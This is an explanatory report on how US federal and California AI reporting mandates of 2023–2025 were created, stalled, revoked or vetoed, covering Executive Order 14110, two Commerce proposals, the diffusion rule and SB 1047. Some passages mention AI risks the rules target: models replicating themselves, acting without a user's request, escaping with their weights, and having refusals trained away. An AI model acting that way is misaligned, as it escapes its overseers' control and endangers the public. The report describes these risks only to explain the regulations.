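# The rescission and stalling of AI reporting mandates in the United States, 2023 to 2025

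## How a duty to report is created and undone in American law

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the federal government and California tried five times to make developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models report on their models, computing clusters or exports. President Joe Biden signed an executive order in October 2023. The Commerce Department proposed two regulations in 2024 and issued a third, on exports, in January 2025. California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. By the summer of 2025, neither government was enforcing any of the five. California, New York and Illinois later enacted narrower laws.

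The five measures took different legal forms, and each measure's form determined who could undo it, by what steps and how fast. Their history is therefore hard to follow without some knowledge of administrative law.

### What a reporting mandate asks for

A reporting mandate is a legal duty on a company to give specified information to a government or to publish it. For example, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), one of the two regulations that never took effect, would have required companies above certain size limits to email the department every quarter with their plans for the next six months. The department would then have sent each company questions to answer within 30 days. These would have covered the model's training, who held its weights (the numerical parameters that make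 up a trained model), how the holders protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour.

Companies would have given those answers to officials in confidence. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the government gather information from industry and restricts what it may publish of what companies submit. Under a public disclosure duty, by contrast, the company posts a document that researchers, journalists and competitors can read and compare with what the company does.

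Confidential reports to an agency and published documents each have advantages. A confidential report can describe security arrangements and unreleased models, which no company would publish and which might be dangerous to publish. But its value depends on the agency reading it, and outsiders cannot easily tell if the agency stops asking for reports. Published documents tend to be less detailed because companies leave out trade secrets, but anyone who looks can see when they are missing.

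### The compute threshold

A government that wants reports only on the most capable models usually identifies them with a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a reporting duty applies. The threshold is commonly 10^26 operations. The Commerce proposal used that figure for training runs and added a separate trigger for computing clusters, which are sets of networked machines. A cluster counted if its network ran faster than 300 gigabits per second and its theoretical top speed exceeded 10^20 operations per second.

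The proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. By that count, a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word): two to make a prediction and roughly four to work out how to correct it. In symbols, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold. A cluster exactly at the Commerce limit would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed. Real clusters run well below that speed, so a month or so is more realistic.

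The proposal set its reporting threshold in computing operations, although the concern was what a model could do, because nobody can measure a model's capability until the model exists and someone has tested it. The proposal's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the 2023 order's term for a broadly capable model that could pose serious risks to security or public safety, depended on judgments about capability, such as whether the model could substantially help non-experts to make biological weapons. A developer knows its compute budget in advance, so the proposal could cover training runs that were still six months away. Larger runs have also tended to produce more capable models, and their cost keeps most universities and small firms below the threshold.

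A threshold based on training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time, because better methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations. It also excludes the computing a model does when it answers, and more computing at that stage can improve its performance on hard tasks.

### Executive orders

An executive order is a written directive from the President and the quickest of the legal forms to create. Under a process President John F. Kennedy set in 1962, the White House budget office reviews a draft and the Attorney General checks its legality before the President signs. Presidents have skipped these steps without legal consequence, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service primer.

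An executive order has legal force only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. Orders generally direct officials and agencies, and usually affect private individuals "only indirectly" (1957 House committee study, quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2001). Biden could not, on his own authority, order a company to hand over its test results, but he could order the Commerce Secretary to use the Defense Production Act, under which Congress had already authorised such demands.

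Executive orders stay in force after a president leaves office, but the next president can revoke them immediately, for any reason, without consulting anyone. Richards gives an example involving a disclosure duty. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered that most federal contracts require the contractor to post a notice telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked George W. Bush's order in January 2009. Each of the three acted within about a month of taking office.

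Congress can stop this cycle by writing an order's terms into a statute, as it did with a series of sanctions on Russia. It did not do so for the 2023 AI order, which President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Proposed rules

Agencies make binding regulations, or rules, under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* sets out the steps. The agency publishes a notice that states its legal authority and the terms or substance of the proposed rule. Anyone may send written comments. The agency considers them, publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Lawyers call this procedure notice and comment.

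Rulemaking is slow. The comment period alone usually lasts 30 to 60 days and can reach 180 or more for a complex rule, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). The agency cannot decide by counting the comments for and against a rule, and it must respond to the major criticisms. If the rule demands information from the public, the agency must also estimate the paperwork burden and get permission from the White House office that reviews regulations.

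A proposed rule binds nobody until the agency issues the final version, so there is nothing to repeal before then. A new president may be able to stop an unfinished rule immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration's Regulations?*, and incoming administrations routinely do so. Within nine days of inauguration, the Reagan, Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama administrations each sent agencies a memorandum holding back pending rules. Such freezes generally exempt rules that a statute or a court requires, but no statute required either of the Commerce proposals. One, from January 2024, would have made cloud-computing providers report foreign customers who trained large models. The other was the quarterly reporting rule of September 2024. Both stalled, which here means that the agency neither finished the rule nor had to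 explain why.

### Rules in force

A final rule is law until someone removes it, and so is an interim final rule, which takes effect before or while the agency collects comments. The agency is then supposed to answer the comments and confirm or amend the rule, but an interim rule can stay in force for a long time without this step. In *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) cite a study which found that agencies never finalised about 60% of the interim final rules they had published since the early 1990s.

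To remove a rule, an agency ordinarily has to go through rulemaking again, because the APA's procedure covers repeal as well as adoption. Courts have typically required the same procedure even when an agency only wants to suspend a rule's effective date or compliance deadlines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. Exceptions include rules that involve foreign affairs and cases where the agency has "good cause" to find that public comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts have historically read good cause narrowly, reserving it for emergencies, but the second Trump administration reads the exceptions broadly. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that about 31% of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 had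 skipped notice and comment. They also describe a 2026 ruling in which a federal court threw out much of an immigration-appeals rule because the agency had skipped that step. The government has appealed. Even a successful challenge can come too late, because the rule takes effect while the case is pending.

Congress can overturn a new rule faster under the Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996. The act requires agencies to submit each new rule to both houses and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to pass a joint resolution of disapproval by simple majority. These procedures matter most in the Senate, where a minority can otherwise block a vote. If the President signs the resolution, the rule is void, and the agency may not issue one that is "substantially the same" unless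 a later statute allows it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* notes that the act does not define that phrase and bars courts from reviewing decisions made under it.

A president will rarely sign away his own administration's rules, so Congress overturns rules under the CRA mainly after an election. Rules that agencies submit in the last 60 legislative days of one Congress get a fresh review period in the next, so a new Congress can overturn rules that an outgoing administration finished late. Congress had overturned 20 rules under the CRA before 2025; in that year alone it passed 22 disapprovals, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). The overturned rules listed in GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* include a securities rule on disclosing payments by oil, gas and mining companies,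 which was overturned in February 2017, and a tax rule that required brokers to report digital-asset sales, which was overturned in April 2025, 101 days after publication. No AI rule appears on the list, whose latest entry dates from April 2026.

An agency can also leave a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of rules in force, but announce that it will not enforce it. Such non-enforcement can require only a press release. On 13 May 2025, two days before the first compliance date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and industrial surveys for the Commerce Department, announced that it would not enforce its AI diffusion rule. This interim final rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, with reporting conditions attached. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and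 Security* (2026) reported that the rule was still in the Code a year later, and concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

The delay is odd because repeal may be easier for export rules than for most others. A provision of the export-control statute (text on govinfo) exempts the functions it covers from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. On a plain reading, BIS could repeal the diffusion rule without first asking for comments.

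### Statutes, vetoes and preemption

A statute is the hardest form to create or remove. Enacting or repealing a federal statute requires the approval of both houses of Congress and the President's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. None of the five measures became a federal statute.

A governor can veto a state bill, as the President can veto a federal one. A veto prevents a reporting duty from ever existing, and the governor needs no comment period or rulemaking record to issue it. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it did not do so after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Sponsors who expect a veto may also narrow a bill so that the governor will sign it. In this report, a duty counts as narrowed when the legislature enacts a version that covers fewer companies, or requires less of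 them, than an earlier version did.

Federal law can displace a state law after it is enacted, which is called preemption. If a state gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, for example, Congress could later pass a law allowing 30. If the federal law sets a ceiling, it bars stricter state rules, and the 15-day deadline no longer applies. If it sets a floor, every developer must meet at least the federal standard, and the state can keep its 15-day deadline. Either law could be described as a national reporting standard. A president cannot preempt state law by order alone, for the same reason that an order alone cannot bind companies. Preemption requires the Constitution, a federal statute, or a regulation authorized by a statute.

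### Five fates

What remains depends on how the duty was undone or blocked. When a president revokes an order, the statute behind it stays, and a successor can reissue the order in a day. A stalled proposal leaves a file of public comments that a later administration could use, though it would probably want fresh ones. When officials stop enforcing a duty, it remains legally in force, and new officials could start applying it without writing a new rule, so a cautious company has a reason to go on keeping records. A vetoed bill leaves only a text for the next session's sponsors to rework. A narrowed law still requires companies to report something, though less than its first supporters wanted.

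| Measure | Legal form | Start | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Signed 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| Commerce rule on foreign cloud customers | Proposed rule | Proposed 29 January 2024 | Stalled; never made final |
| Commerce rule on models and computing clusters | Proposed rule | Proposed 11 September 2024 | Stalled; never made final |
| California SB 1047 | State bill | Passed August 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |
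| AI diffusion rule | Interim final rule | In effect 13 January 2025 | Unenforced since 13 May 2025 |
| California, New York and Illinois transparency laws | State statutes | Enacted from September 2025 | Narrowed |

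## The 2023 executive order and the two Commerce rules that were never finished

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered subjects from watermarks to critical infrastructure. Its reporting mandate was in a single section, 4.2, which gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. She had the same 90 days to propose a regulation that would require cloud-computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

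### What section 4.2 required

The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) placed the first duty on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. These companies had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, about their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs against sophisticated attackers. They had to identify who owned and who held the model weights, and describe the physical and digital security around them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and describe what they had done to make the model safer.

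The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was responsible for writing guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events through software, or replicate itself. But section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that had never checked its model for help with biological weapons had no result to report.

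The second duty applied to any organization or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. The duty applied even to owners that did not develop AI, such as companies that only rent out machines.

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model was hard to apply. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that learn from broad data, mostly without human labels, and work across many contexts. They also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, or be "easily modified" to do so. Paul Scharre, writing for the think tank CNAS (2023), explained the modification clause. Training a foundation model can take thousands of advanced chips and tens of millions of dollars, but modifying one afterwards may cost only a few hundred dollars.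 A user can also easily train away the refusals a company has built in.

The order directed the Commerce Secretary to set technical conditions for reporting and provided interim ones.

### Working out the thresholds

Under the interim conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. The order did not explain the lower threshold, but presumably a specialised biological model could become dangerous at a much smaller size than a general one.

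Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, about the size of the largest model that Meta released in 2024. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is 36% of the general threshold. Its developer would have had to use almost 42 trillion tokens, or nearly triple the number of parameters, before the duty applied.

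The biological threshold was much easier to cross. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 850 billion tokens of sequence data takes about 1.02 × 10^23 operations. A well-funded university laboratory might have a hundred chips, which could do that in about 12 days if each ran at its full theoretical speed of 10^15 operations per second.

The order's interim reporting threshold for clusters was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of the period, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so a cluster would need about 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. With 8-bit numbers the chip is about twice as fast, so about 50,000 would be enough. The order did not specify the number format, which left the size of a reportable cluster uncertain by a factor of two.

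A cluster at the reporting limit could train the 400-billion-parameter model in 100 hours at full speed. Its owner would have had to report the cluster even if it was never used to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, so the government would have learned who could cross the model threshold before anyone had done so.

The regulation that Commerce proposed in September 2024 changed the order's conditions. The order also set a stricter interim test for cloud companies, under which a foreign customer's model counted only if it exceeded the compute threshold and was trained on a cluster of the specified kind.

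| Text | Model condition | Cluster condition |
|---|---|---|
| Order, developers and cluster owners | Over 10^26 operations, or over 10^23 for mainly biological data | 10^20 operations per second; links over 100 gigabits per second; one data centre |
| Order, cloud companies' foreign customers | Over 10^26 operations, on a cluster that meets the next condition | The same as above |
| September 2024 proposal | Training run over 10^26 operations; biological models left to a separate survey | Over 10^20 operations per second; links over 300 gigabits per second; no single-site condition |

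### What Commerce collected in 2024

Commerce began collecting reports before it proposed any regulation for developers. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS described the survey in its September proposal (Federal Register, 2024). BIS already surveyed industries under the Defense Production Act, usually about topics such as supply chains, employment and finances, so it had a procedure and standing approval for the paperwork.

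Compelled reporting therefore took place for at least part of 2024. BIS did not disclose how many companies answered or what they said, and the DPA forbids it to publish such answers unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. As a result, outsiders cannot judge how complete the answers were or whether officials used them.

Few if any finished models are likely to have met the 10^26 threshold at that stage. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing a count of large models by the research group Epoch. No developer is publicly known to have released a model above the threshold before January 2025. xAI released Grok 3, which outside estimates put above the threshold, in February 2025, so its training was probably complete or well advanced when Biden left office. The survey could still have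 produced useful answers, because it covered companies' plans as well as their finished models.

### The cloud rule of January 2024

One of the two proposed rules began under Trump. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, he signed Executive Order 13984, directing Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order targeted hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can trace them. Commerce invited early comments in September 2021 and received 21. It then took more than two years to produce a full proposal.

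Biden's order added AI training to this older project. On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined both sets of requirements in one proposed rule. The rule relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreign persons during a declared emergency. It did not rely on the DPA, so the later dispute over that statute did not affect it.

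The rule would have applied to American companies that rent out processing power, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. Each company would have had to write a customer identification programme. The law firm Steptoe, in *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, compared these programmes to financial institutions' checks against money laundering. A provider would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify this information if the customer was foreign. The checks would also have covered anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or substantially controlled it.

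Foreign firms that resell American cloud services would have needed programmes of their own. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, an American provider would have had 30 days to drop a reseller once it knew, or should have known, that the reseller had not fixed problems the provider had identified. Commerce could also have restricted accounts from countries or people it linked to malicious activity.

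Providers would also have had 15 days to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would have had to at least name the customer and disclose the training run. Deliberate ignorance would not have been an excuse, because the proposed definition of knowledge included being aware that something was highly probable and wilfully avoiding the facts.

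The BIS definition covered any model that could help with some aspect of malicious cyber activity and either met the technical conditions for a dual-use foundation model or had other "technical parameters of concern". The examples ranged from finding software flaws to social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. Most competent language models can draft a deceptive email, so the cyber condition excluded very little. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could capture transactions involving all sufficiently large models. The main limit would have come from technical conditions that the Secretary had not yet published, so companies had to comment on the duty without knowing how many of their customers it would cover.

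A compute threshold would have helped cloud providers, because they often cannot see what a customer is training but know how many chips the customer has rented and for how long. For example, 10,000 chips that are each capable of 10^15 operations per second can perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. A provider that rents them to a customer for that long can therefore rule out a 10^26-operation run without looking at the customer's data. This method fails if the customer trains for a month with each of several providers, since none of them sees the total.

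BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. For the low figure, it counted only the main cloud providers. For the high one, it added every telecommunications reseller in the country, although it thought most of them did not resell cloud services. BIS put the annual cost of running the identification programmes at between $77,880 and about $71.5 million. Even for the higher figure, it assumed only 1,000 new covered accounts per company each year, which seems low for the largest providers.

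BIS had received 522 submissions by the time comments closed on 29 April 2024, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some commenters wanted Commerce to drop the disclosure requirements, while others asked it to cover fewer products and providers. Several proposed other definitions of a large AI model. Commenters also warned that honest AI developers would move to foreign cloud companies to avoid the identity checks, and some providers argued that their existing security measures were sufficient.

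BIS had anticipated some of this. In the 2021 consultation, some commenters had pointed out that skilled hackers would get around identity checks, and others had asked for flexibility and exemptions. In response, the bureau let each provider design a programme to suit its own risks and offered companies that followed good security practices an exemption from the identity checks. It also dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers and left foreign subsidiaries of American companies outside the definition of a provider. But none of these concessions addressed the fear of losing customers to foreign competitors. An American rule cannot bind a foreign company that sells its own computing abroad, so the objection was strong unless allied governments adopted similar rules.

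### The quarterly reporting rule of September 2024

The second proposal, published on 11 September 2024, would have made the one-off survey a regular requirement. Companies would have sent notifications on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year. Because each notification would have covered the next six months, a training run would normally have appeared in two of them before it began.

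A company planning to start a training run above 10^26 operations on 1 September, for example, would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS sent its questions on 1 May, the company would have had to answer by 31 May, three months before training started. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct them. It would have had seven days to answer further questions that only sought clarification, though it could have asked for more time. A company that stopped doing reportable work would have had to confirm this to BIS in each of the next seven quarters.

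The proposal covered far fewer companies than the cloud rule. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected the reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one person's work every quarter. This is a trivial cost for companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on a single training run.

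BIS also changed the definition of a cluster. Under the order, the machines had to be in a single data centre and have network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The proposal dropped the single-site requirement, which would have stopped companies from avoiding the duty by spreading their machines over neighbouring buildings. It also raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters that the order covered. Finally, it specified computing speed "without sparsity", which ruled out using the higher speeds that chip makers quote for calculations in which the chip skips zeros.

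Another change in wording could have mattered more as training methods developed. The order counted all the computing that went into a model, but the draft regulation applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to improve its reasoning, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed the order's threshold. But if the two stages counted as separate training runs, neither would exceed the draft regulation's threshold. BIS defined training to include fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a trained model, but did not make clear whether the stages should be added together.

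### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The most serious legal objection to the developer reports was that they went beyond the purpose of the DPA. Congress passed the act to make sure American industry could supply the armed forces. Critics argued that Biden was using it, without authorisation from Congress, to supervise the safety of a largely civilian technology.

BIS relied on a provision that lets the President obtain information from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act. The provision expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, which the act defines to include homeland security as well as military production.

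BIS argued in the proposal that American defence contractors will need more capable AI models, because other countries are integrating such models into their own defences. Manufacturers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already use AI models, and more capable ones could improve their products. BIS said the government therefore has to know how many companies are developing these models, in case it needs to encourage more. The government also has to know whether the models are reliable, because an unpredictable model in a weapon could kill people, and whether they are secure, because an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It needs to know what dangerous abilities the developers have found so that it can decide whether to invest in protection against hostile users.

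This reasoning is strong for questions about who is building large models and how the builders protect them, which are ordinary questions to ask about a supplier. It is weaker for a test of whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a pathogen. The result describes a threat to the public, and BIS could connect it to industrial supply only through the possibility of later investment in defences. The reference to homeland security and the discretion that the act gives the President both help BIS, but a court might still have asked what limit remained. If the government can demand any fact about a product because the product might one day be useful or dangerous to the military, the power covers most of the economy.

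Opponents could also have used some descriptions of the rule to argue that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was using the DPA to collect information for purposes other than the DPA's. When BIS announced the proposal, it spoke of "safeguarding against potential abuses" as well as of national defence. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) interpreted the reports as advance notice of activities that the government might want to place under export restrictions. Export control is one of BIS's main jobs, but it rests on a different statute.

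No court ruled on the question. A final rule would have given opponents an obvious target for a lawsuit, and Commerce never issued one.

### Compute and secrecy

Critics also objected that a dangerous model could fall below any fixed compute threshold as training methods improve and small models are trained on the outputs of large ones. BIS answered that it would update the technical conditions as the technology changed, which the order required. It kept the 10^26 figure in its first attempt, but few models had come near that figure by then, so there was little reason to change it.

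Defenders of the threshold had a better reply, which was that developers whose models crossed it only had to answer questions. The order did not ban models above 10^26 operations or require a licence for them, so a developer with a harmless model above the threshold lost only some staff time. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold was a more serious failure. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models, but this was only a partial remedy, because neither the threshold nor the survey would have covered a small general model with dangerous abilities.

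The third objection was that the reports could leak. They would have given one agency the location of every large cluster, the plans of every leading developer and the security arrangements for developers' model weights, all of which spies and thieves would want. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

BIS mainly replied that the DPA's confidentiality provision would have covered everything companies submitted. That provision protects a company from officials who want to publish its secrets or a competitor who asks for them, but not from someone who breaks into the agency's computers. The draft also had companies email their first notifications, which would have disclosed plans up to six months ahead. The objection was therefore reasonable, but BIS could have met it with a secure submission system, without giving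 up the reports.

### Why neither rule was final by January 2025

Commerce could meet every deadline in section 4.2 of the order without issuing a final rule. The order gave the Secretary 90 days to "propose" regulations for the cloud rule. It gave her the same 90 days to require information from developers, which BIS did with its survey.

BIS took 317 days from the signing of the order to publish its proposed quarterly reporting rule. In July 2024 the rule was still at the "prerule" stage in the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned regulations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, US Persons Controls* (2024). The rule may have seemed less urgent because BIS already had a first set of answers from the survey.

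Comments on the quarterly rule closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the inauguration. For the rule to take effect by 20 January after the usual 30-day wait, BIS would have had to answer the main criticisms, take the final text through White House review and publish it by 21 December. That was possible for a short rule with few respondents, but only if BIS treated it as a priority. BIS also had many other rules to work on. In late December, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) described a long list of planned export rules, and in January BIS issued the AI diffusion rule.

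A last-minute final rule would also almost certainly have reached Congress late enough for the new Congress to overturn it under the Congressional Review Act. If it had done so, Commerce could not have issued a similar rule. An unfinished proposal does not carry that risk, but there is no evidence that Commerce officials held the rule back for this reason.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation for why the cloud rule was never finished. Its comment period ended 266 days before the inauguration, and the July 2024 agenda already listed it at the final rule stage. Akin had expected Commerce to finish it. Commerce never explained the delay, but BIS still had to decide which products and resellers to cover, how exemptions would work and which AI models counted, and it had 522 submissions to consider. It had also tied a narrow AI reporting duty to identity checks for the whole cloud industry. A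 separate rule on foreign AI training runs would have affected far fewer transactions and might have been quicker to finish.

### Where the two rules stand

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not withdraw either proposal. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported in September that the quarterly rule was still at the final rule stage in the spring 2025 agenda, the latest firm evidence of its formal status. The rule's docket number is BIS-2024-0047, and its agenda identifier is RIN 0694-AJ55.

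The listing is weak evidence that anyone intended to finish the rule. Other entries in the same agenda had target dates in July and August, which had already passed when the report appeared. An agency can carry an entry from one edition to the next without doing any work on it. BIS would also have had to revise the rule's legal basis. The draft cited the DPA, Executive Order 14110, and a 2012 order that passes DPA powers to agencies. The revocation removed only Executive Order 14110, but the draft took its thresholds and most of its questions from that order.

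The status of the cloud rule (docket DOC-2021-0007, RIN 0694-AJ35) is less clear. It is not among the proposed or final rules that Export Compliance Daily listed for spring 2025. That list does include a rule on the security of cloud-computing products, but this is a separate project that appeared alongside the cloud rule on the 2024 list. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* describes two other categories where the missing rule could be: "completed" actions, which include rules an agency has withdrawn, and "long-term" actions, on which the agency expects to do nothing in the next 12 months.

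The second category seems more likely. The federal government's *Regulatory Reform Report* for fiscal year 2025 lists nine completed Commerce actions, and neither AI proposal is among them. This is weak evidence because the report covers only actions under Trump's deregulation order and may omit the withdrawal of a proposal that never took effect. The customer checks are more likely to be revived than the AI reports because they come from the order that Trump himself signed in 2021.

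Commerce has not finalized either rule. In 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order aims to expand voluntary national security oversight of the most capable models but does not require formal licensing.

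## California's SB 1047 and its veto, 2024

Nine days after the Commerce Department proposed its cloud rule, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill was aimed at developers of the same very large models and would have required them to publish documents as well as send reports to officials. Because it would have been a statute, a later governor could not have repealed it alone. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

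Besides disclosure, Wiener's bill would have required developers to take precautions and keep dangerous models off the market, and most of the argument in 2024 was about those duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so the disclosure requirements failed along with the rest.

### The models it covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined until 2027 as models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. Fine-tuning a covered model could create a new one, with a new responsible developer, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The 10^26 figure and the definition of a large computing cluster closely followed the 2023 executive order, which had no cost test.

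The cost test would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. An H100 chip running at 40% of a theoretical 10^15 operations per second performs 4 × 10^14, so a run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour the run costs about $139 million, which meets both tests. If the price falls below about $1.44, the same run costs less than $100 million and the bill no longer covers the model. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency was to update the compute thresholds every year, but it could not have lowered the dollar amounts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing in June, conceded that the legislature might have to step in if dangerous models became that cheap.

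The committee also estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the threshold. Like the federal survey, the bill was meant for the next generation of models.

### What companies would have disclosed

The main document SB 1047 would have required was a safety and security protocol, which a developer had to write and publish before it began training a model. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would shut a model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer could redact passages only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information.

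| Disclosure duty | What the public would have seen | What the Attorney General would have received |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | Redacted copy, before training | Redacted copy; full copy on request |
| Independent audit, every year from 2026 | Redacted report | Redacted report; full report on request |
| Statement of compliance | No duty to publish | Within 30 days of first use or release, then every year |
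| Safety incidents | No duty to publish | Report within 72 hours |
| Cluster customers' records | No duty to publish | On request, for seven years |
| Employees' warnings | Complaints that officials chose to release | Direct reports from protected employees |

The bill required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign the statement of compliance. The statement had to assess the harms the model might enable and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. Reportable incidents included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting without a user's request. An incident counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the company would have been the first to judge whether it did.

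Under SB 1047, a developer that started training a model on 1 February 2026 and released it on 1 September would have had to publish its protocol before training began and send the Attorney General its first statement of compliance by 1 October. If it had discovered on the morning of 10 October that someone had stolen the weights, it would have had until the morning of 13 October to report the theft.

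The bill would have required owners of large clusters to record who their customers were, how they paid, and whether they intended to train a covered model. Unlike the federal cloud proposal, the requirement would have applied to American customers as well as foreign ones. But owners would have had to produce the records only when the Attorney General asked, so the state would not have learned automatically that a customer had begun a large training run.

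The bill's whistleblower provisions would have barred covered developers from silencing or punishing employees who reported violations to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. They also protected employees who warned about any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, even one too small to fall under the bill's other requirements.

### What the bill required beyond disclosure

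Before training, a developer had to protect the model against sophisticated attackers and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess the dangers and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity. The definition excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

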